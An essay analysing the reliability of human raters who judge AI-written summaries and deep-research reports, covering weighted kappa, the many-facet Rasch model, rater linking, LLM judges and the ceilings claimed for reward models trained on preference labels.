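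OpenAI took more care over its raters than most. For *learning to summarize with human feedback*, it hired about 80 contractors, trained them on shared examples and dismissed the weakest. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time when comparing pairs of Reddit summaries, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Carelessness by the raters is therefore unlikely to explain most of the remaining disagreement.

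The 2026 reanalysis covers 6,312 ratings by 15 raters across 639 articles and 19 systems. The 19 systems include two baselines, which are the human-written reference summaries and the first three sentences of each article.

### Agreement when most scores are sevens

Many of the summaries had only one rater. For the 371 with at least two, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report kappa weighted by squared distance. I calculated the last column below by treating each kappa as the reliability of one rater and applying the Spearman–Brown formula.

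| Scale | Weighted kappa | 95% interval | Raters needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | .50 | .41 to .58 | 4 |
| Content coverage | .48 | .39 to .56 | 5 |
| Overall quality | .47 | .38 to .56 | 5 |
| Coherence | .31 | .21 to .40 | 9 |

Most raters gave mainly sevens for accuracy and coherence. When nearly every score is a 7, chance agreement is high, so even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on yes-or-no verdicts for 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was .18 when 52 of those agreements were "yes", and .77 when the data were altered so that 27 were "yes" and 26 were "no".

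Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish are too generous in calling their low kappas an artefact of the skew, because a low kappa also correctly indicates that one rater's scores do little to separate these summaries. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, differed by one point only about 9% of the time, and differed by two points or more 22.6% of the time. This is probably because the rubric capped accuracy at 5 if a summary contained anything not in the article, so a rater who noticed one unsupported detail would score it at least two points lower than a rater who missed it.

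### How a harsh rater can reverse a ranking

Suppose system A is one point better than system B, and each has written ten reports. One rater always scores two points lower than the other, and by chance the harsh rater gets most of A's reports. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Harsh rater | Lenient rater | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 reports, all scored 5 | 2 reports, all scored 7 | 5.4 |
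| System B | 2 reports, all scored 4 | 8 reports, all scored 6 | 5.6 |

B appears to be better, although both raters gave A the higher scores. An analyst who knows that the raters are two points apart can correct for the difference by adding one point to the harsh rater's scores and subtracting one from the lenient rater's. A then averages 6 and B averages 5.

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. A rater with high centrality stays near the middle, giving perhaps only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, which makes good and bad outputs look more alike. The opposite habit, extremity, exaggerates the differences.

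### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates these habits together with the quality of the outputs. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, the formula is

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j gives output n score k on scale i rather than the score just below it. If the right side is 0, the two scores are equally likely. Each additional unit, called a logit, multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

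- θₙ is the quality of the output, which is what the evaluator wants to know.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the scale. If raters give high marks for coherence more readily than for coverage, coherence has the lower value.
- ρⱼ is the rater's severity.
- τⱼₖ is a threshold that shows how hard it is to get this rater to move from score k − 1 to score k.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 2, the scale has a difficulty of −.5, and the threshold for moving from 6 to 7 is .5. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the right side is 2 + .5 − 1 − .5 = 1, so a 7 is 2.7 times as likely as a 6. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the sum is 3, and a 7 is 20 times as likely as a 6. The model uses odds rather than points because the scale stops at 7. Lenient raters can't go above that, so the gap in points between them and harsh raters shrinks for the best summaries.

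A rater who almost never gives a 1 or a 7 has outer thresholds that are far apart, so a large standard deviation among a rater's thresholds indicates centrality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler version in which all raters share the same thresholds, so it corrects for severity but not for centrality.

Among OpenAI's raters, numbers 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and numbers 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also strongly favoured the middle of the scale. The three severe raters were the only ones whose scores did not cluster at 7. They may have been too harsh, or may have noticed faults the others missed.

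The model measures severity against the other raters, not an outside standard, so it cannot separate undue harshness from greater care. If most of a panel overlooks unsupported claims, the careful minority will look severe, and the adjustment will raise the scores of whatever they read. This concern has some empirical support. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, applied the model to 1,259 examiners in a British clinical exam for doctors and found that the more experienced examiners tended to be harsher.

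### Linking raters who read different outputs

In the invented example, both raters scored both systems. If the harsh rater had read only A's reports and the lenient rater only B's, the averages would have been 5 and 6, and no statistical model could have separated the effect of the raters from that of the systems.

Raters therefore have to be linked, though the links can be indirect. In the doctors' exam, two examiners watched every encounter and marked it separately. If examiner A works with B, B with C, and C with D, all four can be placed on one severity scale. Examiners at another centre remain on a separate scale until one of them examines with someone from the first group.

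A small number of ratings can build such a chain. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each scored four of 198 pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. The last rater shared two with the first, so the chain connected every rater to every other. The same plan would work for long reports and would require two readings of each report.

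The amount of overlap needed for accurate results is less clear. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated pairs of tests that shared some raters and tasks. When every rater scored everything, two shared tasks and one shared rater were enough in the main scenario. With 80% of the possible ratings missing, the tests needed about six shared raters and tasks in total, or ten when there were 1,000 examinees and 20 raters. With 90% missing, the larger test needed twelve. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* cites guidance that as little as 7% linking data is adequate, but finds very little evidence for it and conflicting results on how many shared performances are needed.

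A summary that only one of OpenAI's 15 raters scored is missing 93% of its possible ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish consider the links between raters sufficient because some summaries had two raters and raters scored several summaries of the same article. The second reason is weak, since the formula has no term for the article and so treats two summaries of one article as unrelated. They also fitted the model separately for each system, which leaves an average of about 20 double-rated summaries per fit (371/19). Linking all 15 raters takes at least 14 double-rated summaries, and more if any of them pair raters who are already linked.

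Random assignment can partly make up for missing links, because it should make each rater's batch about equally good. Differences between the raters' averages then mostly reflect severity. This works better with large batches than with the handful of long reports an expert has time to read.

### A new ranking and its scale

T5, a Google model trained on news summaries, had the highest raw average for overall quality in Stiennon and colleagues' data, at 5.92. The human-written summaries averaged 5.54, Stiennon and colleagues' own model trained on news summaries averaged 5.40, and their larger and smaller models trained with human feedback averaged 5.25 and 4.86. After the Rasch adjustment, the two human-feedback models ranked above every other model and the human-written summaries, with T5 third. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient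 raters scored them.

The study's design makes that explanation doubtful. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater would then lower all 19 scores alike, with little effect on the ranking, as in the emoji study. But 19 summaries for each of 639 articles would be 12,141 summaries, and the paper reports only 6,312 ratings, or about ten per article. Some systems may therefore have had harsher raters than others, but the paper does not show that the imbalance was large enough to move a model from more than a point behind T5 to ahead of it.

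Part of the change appeared even without correcting for raters. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a second statistical model with no rater terms, the larger human-feedback model rose from third to second among the models.

The most serious problem is that the paper fitted the model separately to each system. Within one fit, the formula depends only on the difference between quality and severity, so raising every θ and every ρ by one logit leaves all the predictions unchanged. Low scores can therefore equally well mean poor summaries or harsh raters, and an analyst has to fix a zero point by convention. Setting average quality to zero in each fit would give every system the same average, so the systems could not be ranked by it. Setting average severity to zero would measure each system relative to the raters who scored it. The paper does not say which convention it used.

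*Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (Uto and Aramaki, 2024) explains that scales from separate fits generally differ and need linking, unless the groups can be assumed to have the same distributions of ability and of rater characteristics. Linking means shifting and stretching one scale to match the other. A comparison of systems cannot assume equal ability, because it is meant to test whether ability differs.

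Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with system as an additional facet, but could not estimate it. A likely reason is that every summary belongs to one system, so the model cannot separate the effect of a system from the effects of its summaries. If so, the remedy is to leave out the system term, fit all the summaries together with one severity per rater, and then average the adjusted qualities for each system. Until someone does that, the new ranking is unproven, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish themselves call their results a proof of concept.

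The old ranking also has a weakness that no correction for raters would fix. Raters gave higher scores to longer summaries, and T5's summaries averaged 316 characters, while the larger human-feedback model's averaged 175. Stiennon and colleagues found that the human-feedback model nearly matched T5 at similar lengths.

### Adjusting scores and planning studies

The Rasch model and generalizability theory provide different information about the same ratings. According to *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, the Rasch model gives individual estimates adjusted for the other facets, while generalizability theory usually gives a group-level overview of how much each facet contributes. A manager can use a Rasch analysis to find out that rater 10 needs retraining, or to raise the score of a report that had a harsh rater. The manager needs variance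 components and a D study to decide whether the next study should pay for more raters or more tasks.

Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters often changes little. In the doctors' exam, differences between examiners accounted for 12% of the variance from candidates, stations and examiners, but adjusting the marks would have changed the result for only 4.1% of the 10,145 candidates. McManus and colleagues suggest that pairing a harsh examiner with a lenient one may be better, because the raw marks can then be used without adjustment.

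The standard Rasch model also does not account for the system-by-rater interaction, because it gives each rater a single severity for all outputs. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that constant severity may be unrealistic and proposes a more flexible model. Followers of the Rasch tradition prefer to keep the simple model and, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026), treat poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured. In the OpenAI data, the same rater's estimated severity varied from system to system. This could reflect a real interaction, but small samples and separate scales could also produce it.

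The model has another limitation when a summary has only one rater. If that rater happens to dislike the summary, they may mark it down on all four scales. The model treats the four scores as separate evidence of low quality, whereas in generalizability theory the shared dislike would count as error.

### Raters who read the whole book

A year later, OpenAI researchers extended this kind of evaluation from news summaries, which a rater can check against the article in one sitting, to summaries of entire books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and assigned two raters to each. Each rater read the book, wrote a summary, and then scored the models' summaries and the other rater's from 1 to 7.

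Reading one book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took over an hour more. The 80 readings therefore took at least 960 hours, before any scoring. The models wrote several summaries of each book, and the same two people could judge them all. Scoring another system therefore added little time, but adding another book required two more readings.

The two raters agreed on which of the models' summaries was better nearly 80% of the time, compared with 73% for raters in the main Reddit evaluation a year earlier. If chance agreement is 50%, those rates correspond to kappas of about .6 and .46 (neither is in the papers). Reading the whole book may have helped raters agree, but the books study also compared systems of very different quality, which makes agreement easier. On average, the models' summaries were still much worse than the human ones, though over 5% of the best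 model's summaries scored 6 out of 7.

Having raters read whole books was too expensive for training, so the model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Raters judged each step only against the text the model had been given, which was more than 50 times faster than reading a book and summarizing it. Raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. The finished book summaries scored significantly lower than any of the separate steps because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

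Anyone who checked only a single step would have missed some of those errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he wanted to marry her. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance. Raters who saw only the model's summary of that passage could all have wrongly agreed that the higher-level summary built from it was accurate.

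## Deep-research reports ranked by experts

Deep-research systems search the web or a library of papers and answer a question with a long report full of citations. Few people know a subject well enough to judge such a report, and those who do often disagree. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined that disagreement in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. Their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, had built ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores computer science reports, and they wanted to know how well its scores matched experts' opinions. They did not use generalizability theory, so the variance components below are illustrations, not estimates from their data.

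### Ranking three reports at a time

Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, ranked reports from six systems. For each question, an expert read three reports and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. The study covered 200 questions with two experts on each, which made 400 rankings and at least 300 hours of work. At the average pay of $31 an hour, that comes to roughly $10,000, though the paper doesn't give a total.

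Each ranking of three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, for a total of 600. These comparisons are not independent, because an expert who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. They therefore carry less information than 600 independent comparisons would.

Before ranking the reports on another 45 questions, one expert per question marked irrelevant passages in each report, rated on a five-point scale how fully it covered what it should, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. This took 90 minutes per set of reports. The LLM judge scores the same qualities, with two separate scores for citations, and averages the scores into an overall score.

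### What 55% agreement means

The two experts gave the same verdict ("A", "B" or "tie") on 55.0% of pairs. If one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as a disagreement.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often raters declare ties. If they do so with probability t and otherwise choose either report equally often, two raters who judged at random would agree with probability

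t² + (1 − t)²/2

This is 50% if they never declare ties and 33% if they do so for a third of pairs. There are 13 ways to rank three reports when ties are allowed, and picking among them at random gives 35%. With that figure for chance, kappa is (.55 − .35)/(1 − .35) = .31. (The chance figures and the kappa are not from the paper.)

Ties explain much of the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% if they give half credit when only one expert declares a tie. That cannot be right, since half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%. The figure would make sense if they gave full credit. In that case, the experts would have picked opposite winners for 17.1% of pairs and agreed on up to 76% of the pairs where both named a winner. Opposite picks made up an even smaller share of the disagreements in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where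 people compared AI-written research ideas. Two raters gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and contradicted each other only 10% of the time.

Experts also agree less when the systems they compare are closer in quality. They agreed on 73.1% of pairs when the reports came from the systems they had ranked first and last overall, and on 55.3% when the reports came from their top two.

### Agreement on other benchmarks

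Hwang and colleagues compared their results with five other benchmarks that had tested an LLM judge against people's pairwise preferences: OpenScholar, ResearchQA, DeepResearch-ReportEval, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) and *DeepResearchGym* (2025).

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between raters | Agreement between LLM judge and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
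| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | 4 | not given | 61.1% |
| *DeepResearchGym* | 7 | kappa .87 | kappa .72 |

These results don't show that ResearchQA had better raters than ScholarQA-CS2, because the studies used different systems, questions and raters, and a study that forces a choice between two reports has a chance agreement of 50% instead of about 35%. If both choices were equally common, the kappa of .87 for *DeepResearchGym* corresponds to about 93% raw agreement. But all seven of its raters were co-authors of the paper, and colleagues who have designed a benchmark together probably share a view of what makes a report good. By contrast, *DeepResearch Bench* recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees, gave each at most three questions, and provided only basic scoring criteria.

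*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) reported 69.8% agreement between raters, but this figure is impossible to interpret because the individual votes are no longer available and the treatment of ties cannot be reconstructed. In a later check, two new raters agreed on 13 of 20 pairs. The 95% interval for that result is about 43% to 82%, which covers most of the percentages in the table.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its LLM-based evaluator matched a single reviewer's preferences on 86.25% of 80 pairs of reports. With only one reviewer, the result cannot show whether the evaluator recognizes better reports or happens to share that person's taste. The evaluator also identified none of the seven pairs that the reviewer called ties.

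### Why systems are easier to rank than reports

Hwang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the benchmark matched the experts. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| | All data | Cases where experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | .40 | .60 |
| Systems, without Elicit | .70 | 1.00 |
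| Single reports | .25 | .36 |

The right-hand column is higher partly because dropping disputed cases removes the close calls.

An example with invented numbers shows how a panel can rank systems well despite unreliable verdicts on single reports. Suppose the variance components are 1 for systems, 3 for system by question, .5 for system by rater and 5.5 for the residual. Two experts' average score for one report has a coefficient of

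(1 + 3) / [(1 + 3) + (.5 + 5.5)/2] = .57

as a measure of that report. In this study each system supplied about 100 reports, with two readings of each and five experts in total. The coefficient for a system's average is therefore about

1 / [1 + 3/100 + .5/5 + 5.5/200] = .86

Averaging over 100 reports removes nearly all the error from particular questions and from experts' reactions to single reports. It does not reduce the system-by-rater term, so the coefficient could not exceed 1/(1 + .5/5) = .91 even with unlimited questions.

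Averaging also doesn't remove effects shared by all of a system's reports. Elicit, a commercial research assistant, ranked second on the benchmark but only fifth with the experts. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format to hide which system wrote them, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports harder to read. If so, averaging over more questions would not have removed the effect. Treating the correlations without Elicit as the true ones would be risky, however, because Hwang and colleagues excluded it after seeing that it caused disagreement.

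Changing the LLM judge did not help much either. Hwang and colleagues reran the benchmark with six judges from three companies, and the judges agreed with the experts on 51% to 58% of pairs. The judges' overall scores correlated with one another at .73 to .92. The judges may share errors, as the simulated judges in Kishore's data did.

The correlations for systems are imprecise because there were only six systems. In the experts' order of preference, the systems ranked 1st, 3rd, 5th, 4th, 2nd and 6th on the benchmark. Those ranks give a tau of .47, and a random order would give a tau at least that high about 14% of the time. (The paper's .40 is slightly lower, perhaps because it averages the results for two sets of questions.) Benchmark and human rankings agreed more closely in *LifeSearch* (2026), with a tau of .81 for seven more recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

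A high correlation with experts' average scores for each system is also weak evidence that an LLM judge is good. In *DeepResearch Bench*, a judge with a simple prompt had a correlation of .989 with the experts' average scores for four systems, and the full scoring method had .995. The simple prompt agreed with the experts on 58.9% of pairs of reports, and the full method on 71.3%. Almost any sensible judge can rank four clearly different systems, so only comparing individual reports showed which judge was better.

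For individual questions, the full method's correlation with the experts averaged .60. This average excludes 13 of the 50 questions because the experts' intraclass correlation on them was negative, which the paper takes as a sign of poor reliability. But an estimate from three raters and four reports is very noisy. If the true reliability of one rater were .3 on every question, about 27% of the estimates would be negative by chance, close to the 26% that the study excluded. This calculation is not in the paper and assumes normally distributed scores. The excluded questions may have been no harder to judge than the others, and leaving them out probably made the .60 too high.

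Agreement on single reports can be higher. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts scored six reports on each of 12 topics. Within a topic, the average tau between the benchmark's scores and the experts' mean scores was between .70 and .75. Averaging the three experts' scores probably helped, but the contrast with .25 could also be due to differences in how much the systems varied in quality.

### Near-experts and deep experts

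Hwang and colleagues used the 45 extra questions to test whether expertise matters. In the near-expert condition, four of the experts judged reports on benchmark questions in or near their own fields. In the deep-expert condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the answers. The table shows how often the LLM judge agreed with the expert about which of two reports was better, overall and on each quality.

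| Judgment | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations support the claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

On overall preference, the LLM judge agreed more closely with near-experts (tau = .50) than with deep experts (tau = .25). Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist. They suggest that specialists, who know the literature, expect more support for a claim before accepting it.

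The evidence for this is thin. The near-expert figures come from 60 pairs and the deep-expert figures from 75. Even if all the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the change in overall agreement (not reported in the paper) would run from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 9. For relevance, the interval (also not in the paper) would run from a fall of 6 to a rise of 28, and tau fell slightly, from .26 to .23. The deep-expert condition also had different questions and one additional expert, and it replaced Elicit, the main source of disagreement, with another system. Replacing Elicit should have made agreement easier, so it might explain the rise for relevance but not the fall in overall agreement.

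We can't tell from these figures whether deep experts agree more with one another, because only one expert judged each set of reports (the "problem of one"). Specialists might agree more because they notice the same faults, or less because each has firm views about the field. An evaluator who plans to hire specialists needs two of them to read at least some of the same reports.

Better LLM judges have not settled the matter. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 short research ideas, and their scores correlated .57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated .59 with theirs, which the paper takes as support for using it as a judge. But one expert's scores contain that expert's own random error. A judge that perfectly captured the experts' shared opinion would correlate √.57 = .75 with a single expert, and more with their average, so matching the agreement between experts still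 leaves room for improvement. (The .75 is not in the paper.)

### Error or taste

Adding raters brings the average closer to the right answer if experts disagree because some of them missed a fault, but if they disagree because they want different things, the average is a compromise that may suit few readers. *CompareDR* gives the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumers. One forecasts total spending under several assumptions, and the other describes groups of customers and what they might buy. An economist could reasonably prefer the first and a retailer the second, without either having misread anything.

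Hwang and colleagues think most of the disagreement they found is of this kind. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether claims had full support. Such preferences would produce a system-by-rater interaction if some systems consistently cite more than others. However, each expert ranked at most ten sets of reports in this part of the study, and with five experts and several qualities, some differences in the correlations would appear by chance.

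In a follow-up, experts reviewed 151 cases where they and the LLM judge had disagreed about relevance, with the judge's reasons shown where available. They could keep their answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, which suggests they had made more mistakes, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. But the experts saw arguments only for the judge's side, and calling a difference subjective is an easy way to avoid admitting an error.

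Other studies support both explanations. Experts in *DeepFact* (2026) were right about only 60.8% of the claims they checked in reports on their own specialities, so error is common even among specialists. Raters who compared 5,651 pairs of reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed more on reports about law than on those about art, as one would expect if taste matters.

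A better test would have experts rank the same reports again some weeks later. If an expert's verdict changes, the original disagreement was probably noise. If it stays the same, the expert has either a real preference or a persistent misconception, and a discussion with someone who disagrees might reveal which.

When tastes differ, the evaluator has to decide whose opinion to use. Hwang and colleagues recommend specialists for judging technical detail and near-experts for predicting what a general researcher would think. Brennan described the same choice between college instructors and high-school teachers as essay raters. A benchmark that serves both specialists and general researchers should report their rankings separately, because a single average would hide the differences between them.

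### Adjudication and rubrics in ReportLogic

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce disagreement by having raters judge only the logic of a report, such as whether its numbers contradict one another or its causal claims have an explanation. All 25 raters had at least a master's degree. Three of them compared each pair of reports on eight aspects of logic and then overall, and the majority verdict became the label. If all three disagreed, or the pair seemed ambiguous, a more senior expert read both reports and the raters' reasons. The expert then either chose the verdict that the rubric best supported or wrote down which criteria should decide the case and applied them.

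The raters earned about $28 per rated instance, but the paper does not specify whether this was for each rater or for all three together. The 1,572 pairs with human labels therefore cost about $132,000 or $44,000, respectively, before adjudication (these totals are not in the paper).

In a test on 200 pairs, Zhao and colleagues compared three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Fleiss's kappa | Raw agreement |
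|---|---|---|
| No rubric | .37 | 70.1% |
| Fixed definitions of the eight aspects | .67 | 78.7% |
| Rubric written for each pair | .71 | 81.7% |

Raw agreement rose by less than 12 points while kappa almost doubled. The published figures imply that chance agreement fell from about 53% to 37%, probably because raters with a rubric spread their verdicts more evenly over the three options. If chance agreement had stayed at 53%, kappa would have reached only about .61, which is still a large improvement. Most of the improvement came from the fixed definitions.

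The rubrics for individual pairs added less and carried more risk. An LLM read both reports and wrote rubrics specifying which passages raters should inspect and what good and bad answers would look like. Raters who look at the same passages will agree more, but they may all miss a flaw elsewhere in the report. Raters had to check that each rubric made sense before using it, but this check catches a confusing question more easily than a missing one. Even with these rubrics, kappa for internal consistency was only .42, perhaps because contradictory passages can be many pages apart.

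Adjudication works best for disagreements about facts, such as whether two percentages can both be true. When readers want different things from a report, the adjudicator's verdict is just one more preference, and a single final label makes a divided panel look unanimous. Keeping the three original votes takes no extra work and lets later users tell clear cases from disputed ones.

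## Preference labels for long reports and the reward models trained on them

Experts' verdicts on reports also serve as training data. Training a system to write better reports requires a score for every draft it produces, and there are far more drafts than experts can read. Developers therefore usually train a reward model on a limited number of human preferences and use it to score the drafts, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. Errors in the preferences can pass into the reward model, and from there into the reports.

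For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, researchers at Tencent and two Chinese universities collected preferences on 5,651 pairs of reports, with both reports in a pair answering the same question. They removed reports with obvious errors and kept the two best, because a model learns little from a pair with an easy winner. That choice also makes disagreement more likely.

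The 16 raters all had at least a master's degree, and three of them judged each pair. They had to read both reports in full before comparing them, could not declare a tie, and wrote down the main reason for their choice. The instructions suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, so these raters had at most half as long for each report and can't have checked many of the citations. At this pace, the 16,953 judgments would take 2,800 to 4,200 hours (the paper gives no total).

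Two raters chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Chance agreement is 50% with no ties and a random left-right order, so Fleiss's kappa is (.714 − .5)/(1 − .5) = .428. If kappa is the reliability of one vote, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of .69 for three votes, and reaching .80 would take six.

Agreement varied by topic. The last column below converts the paper's kappas back to raw agreement, again with 50% for chance.

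| Topic | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | .503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | .476 | 74% |
| Daily life | .371 | 69% |
| Arts | .348 | 67% |

The paper attributes the pattern to how verifiable or subjective each topic is, but the two reports on an arts question may also have been closer in quality.

Some of the agreement may come from training. Raters practised on 20 pairs and had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of them, which taught them the researchers' standards. The same pairs made up 5% of every later batch, as a check. If the raters split the work equally, each saw every practice pair two or three more times and may have remembered the answer.

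### From votes to a rubric generator

The researchers used the majority verdicts to train a model that writes rubrics. The model takes only the question as input and produces a list of weighted criteria, about 13 on average. For a report on common network failures, one criterion gave credit for describing several kinds of failure (weight 5), and another deducted points for technical errors (weight −2).

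An LLM judge rates both reports from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and a report's score is the weighted average of its ratings. The generator receives a reward of +1 if the report that most raters preferred gets the higher score, and −1 otherwise. It also receives up to 4 points when another LLM rates the rubric as sensible, and loses a point if the format is invalid. The generator writes several rubrics for the same question, and training makes it more likely to write rubrics like those with the highest rewards. The trained generator and the LLM judge together serve as a reward model.

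The generator's rubrics matched the majority's choice on 65.68% of held-out test pairs. GPT-5 matched it on 59.93% when choosing between the reports directly, and a fixed rubric for all questions matched it on 48.78%, no better than chance. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 574 pairs, which would give the 65.68% a 95% interval of about 62% to 70%. Without the LLM's evaluation of the rubric, the generator reached 64.81%, a difference of five pairs.

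### Is 71.4% an upper bound?

The paper says the 71.4% agreement between raters "acts as a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. It concludes that the generator has closed most of the gap and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

However, 71.4% is how often two individual raters agree, and either of them may be wrong. The test compares the generator with the majority of three raters, who are wrong less often than one. A perfect predictor, meaning one that always picks the report most such raters would prefer, disagrees with the majority only when these three happen to have voted the other way. How often that happens depends on which pairs cause the disagreement. (The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of random flips are not in the papers, except where the text says so.)

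Suppose first that every pair is equally hard and each rater independently picks the better report with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = .714, so p = .827

The majority of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = .566 + .355 = .921

A perfect predictor would therefore match the majority label 92% of the time.

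Now suppose instead that some pairs are clear, so that everyone agrees, and the rest are coin flips on which each rater is equally likely to choose either report. If c is the share of clear pairs, then

c + (1 − c)/2 = .714, so c = .428

A perfect predictor matches the majority on every clear pair and on half of the coin-flip pairs, so its accuracy is .428 + .572/2 = .714. The paper's figure is the ceiling only in this case.

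Real data probably lie between the two. If a rater picks the better report of a given pair with probability p, let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain choice. Two raters agree on that pair with probability (1 + d²)/2, so the average of d² over all pairs must equal kappa, .428. A perfect predictor matches the majority of three raters with probability ½ + (3d − d³)/4. This probability, plotted against d², is a curve that bends downwards, so its average is highest when all pairs have the same d and lowest when every d is 0 or 1. The ceiling is therefore between 71.4%, which the paper gives as the upper bound, and 92.1%.

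The generator's 65.68% is 73% of the way from chance to a ceiling of 71.4%, but only 37% of the way to a ceiling of 92.1%. If the ceiling were 92.1%, most of the remaining error would come from the model.

### Data that would settle the question

The share of unanimous pairs cannot show where the disagreement comes from, because it follows from the rate of agreement between votes (71.4%). With three votes, a pair that splits 2–1 contains one agreement out of three possible, so the unanimous share must be (3 × .714 − 1)/2 = 57.1%. The reported 57.8% is slightly higher, perhaps because a few pairs received a fourth vote.

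Five votes per pair would distinguish the two cases. The table shows the vote splits that each case predicts for the long reports. It also includes a dataset with five votes per pair from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which professional designers compared graphics from four image generators.

| | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, if all pairs are equally hard | 39% | 41% | 20% |
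| Reports, if pairs are clear or coin flips | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Designs, if all pairs are equally hard | 16% | 39% | 45% |
| Designs, if pairs are clear or coin flips | 21% | 27% | 53% |
| Designs, actual votes | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% |

The designers' votes are much closer to the equal-difficulty prediction. For the reports, two extra votes on each of 200 pairs would probably be enough to distinguish the two cases, since the expected number of 3–2 splits is about 41 in one and 72 in the other. This would add 67 to 100 hours of reading to the thousands already spent.

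The existing labels could also be used to test whether split votes are coin flips. Raters split 2–1 on about 240 of the test pairs. If these were all coin flips, no predictor could average above 50% on them, whereas a perfect predictor would score 83% if all pairs were equally hard. A score clearly above 50% would therefore rule out the pure coin-flip case, but the paper gives only overall accuracy. Raters were also able to record how confident they were, and low confidence on the split pairs would suggest coin flips. The researchers used these ratings only to decide which pairs needed new votes.

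Coin-flip pairs do occur in practice. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) took pairs of synthetic speech recordings with 15 votes per pair and split the listeners into random halves. If listeners have even a modest common preference, the majorities of two groups that size will usually match. The majorities matched only 53% of the time on clean recordings from four commercial systems, compared with 81% on older recordings with audible defects. Long reports could resemble the designs or the clean speech, and three votes per pair are too few to tell which.

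Published ceilings often contain a further error. Zhu and colleagues give .741 as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but their formula counts the designer's own vote as part of that majority. On a pair that splits 3–2, a designer on the winning side faces a 2–2 tie among the others, and one on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority for the other image. With half credit for ties, the correct figure is

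.173 × 1 + .361 × .8 + .466 × .3 = .60

A small model trained on the designers' choices scored .611. The paper describes this as approaching the single-rater ceiling, but the model's score reaches the corrected ceiling.

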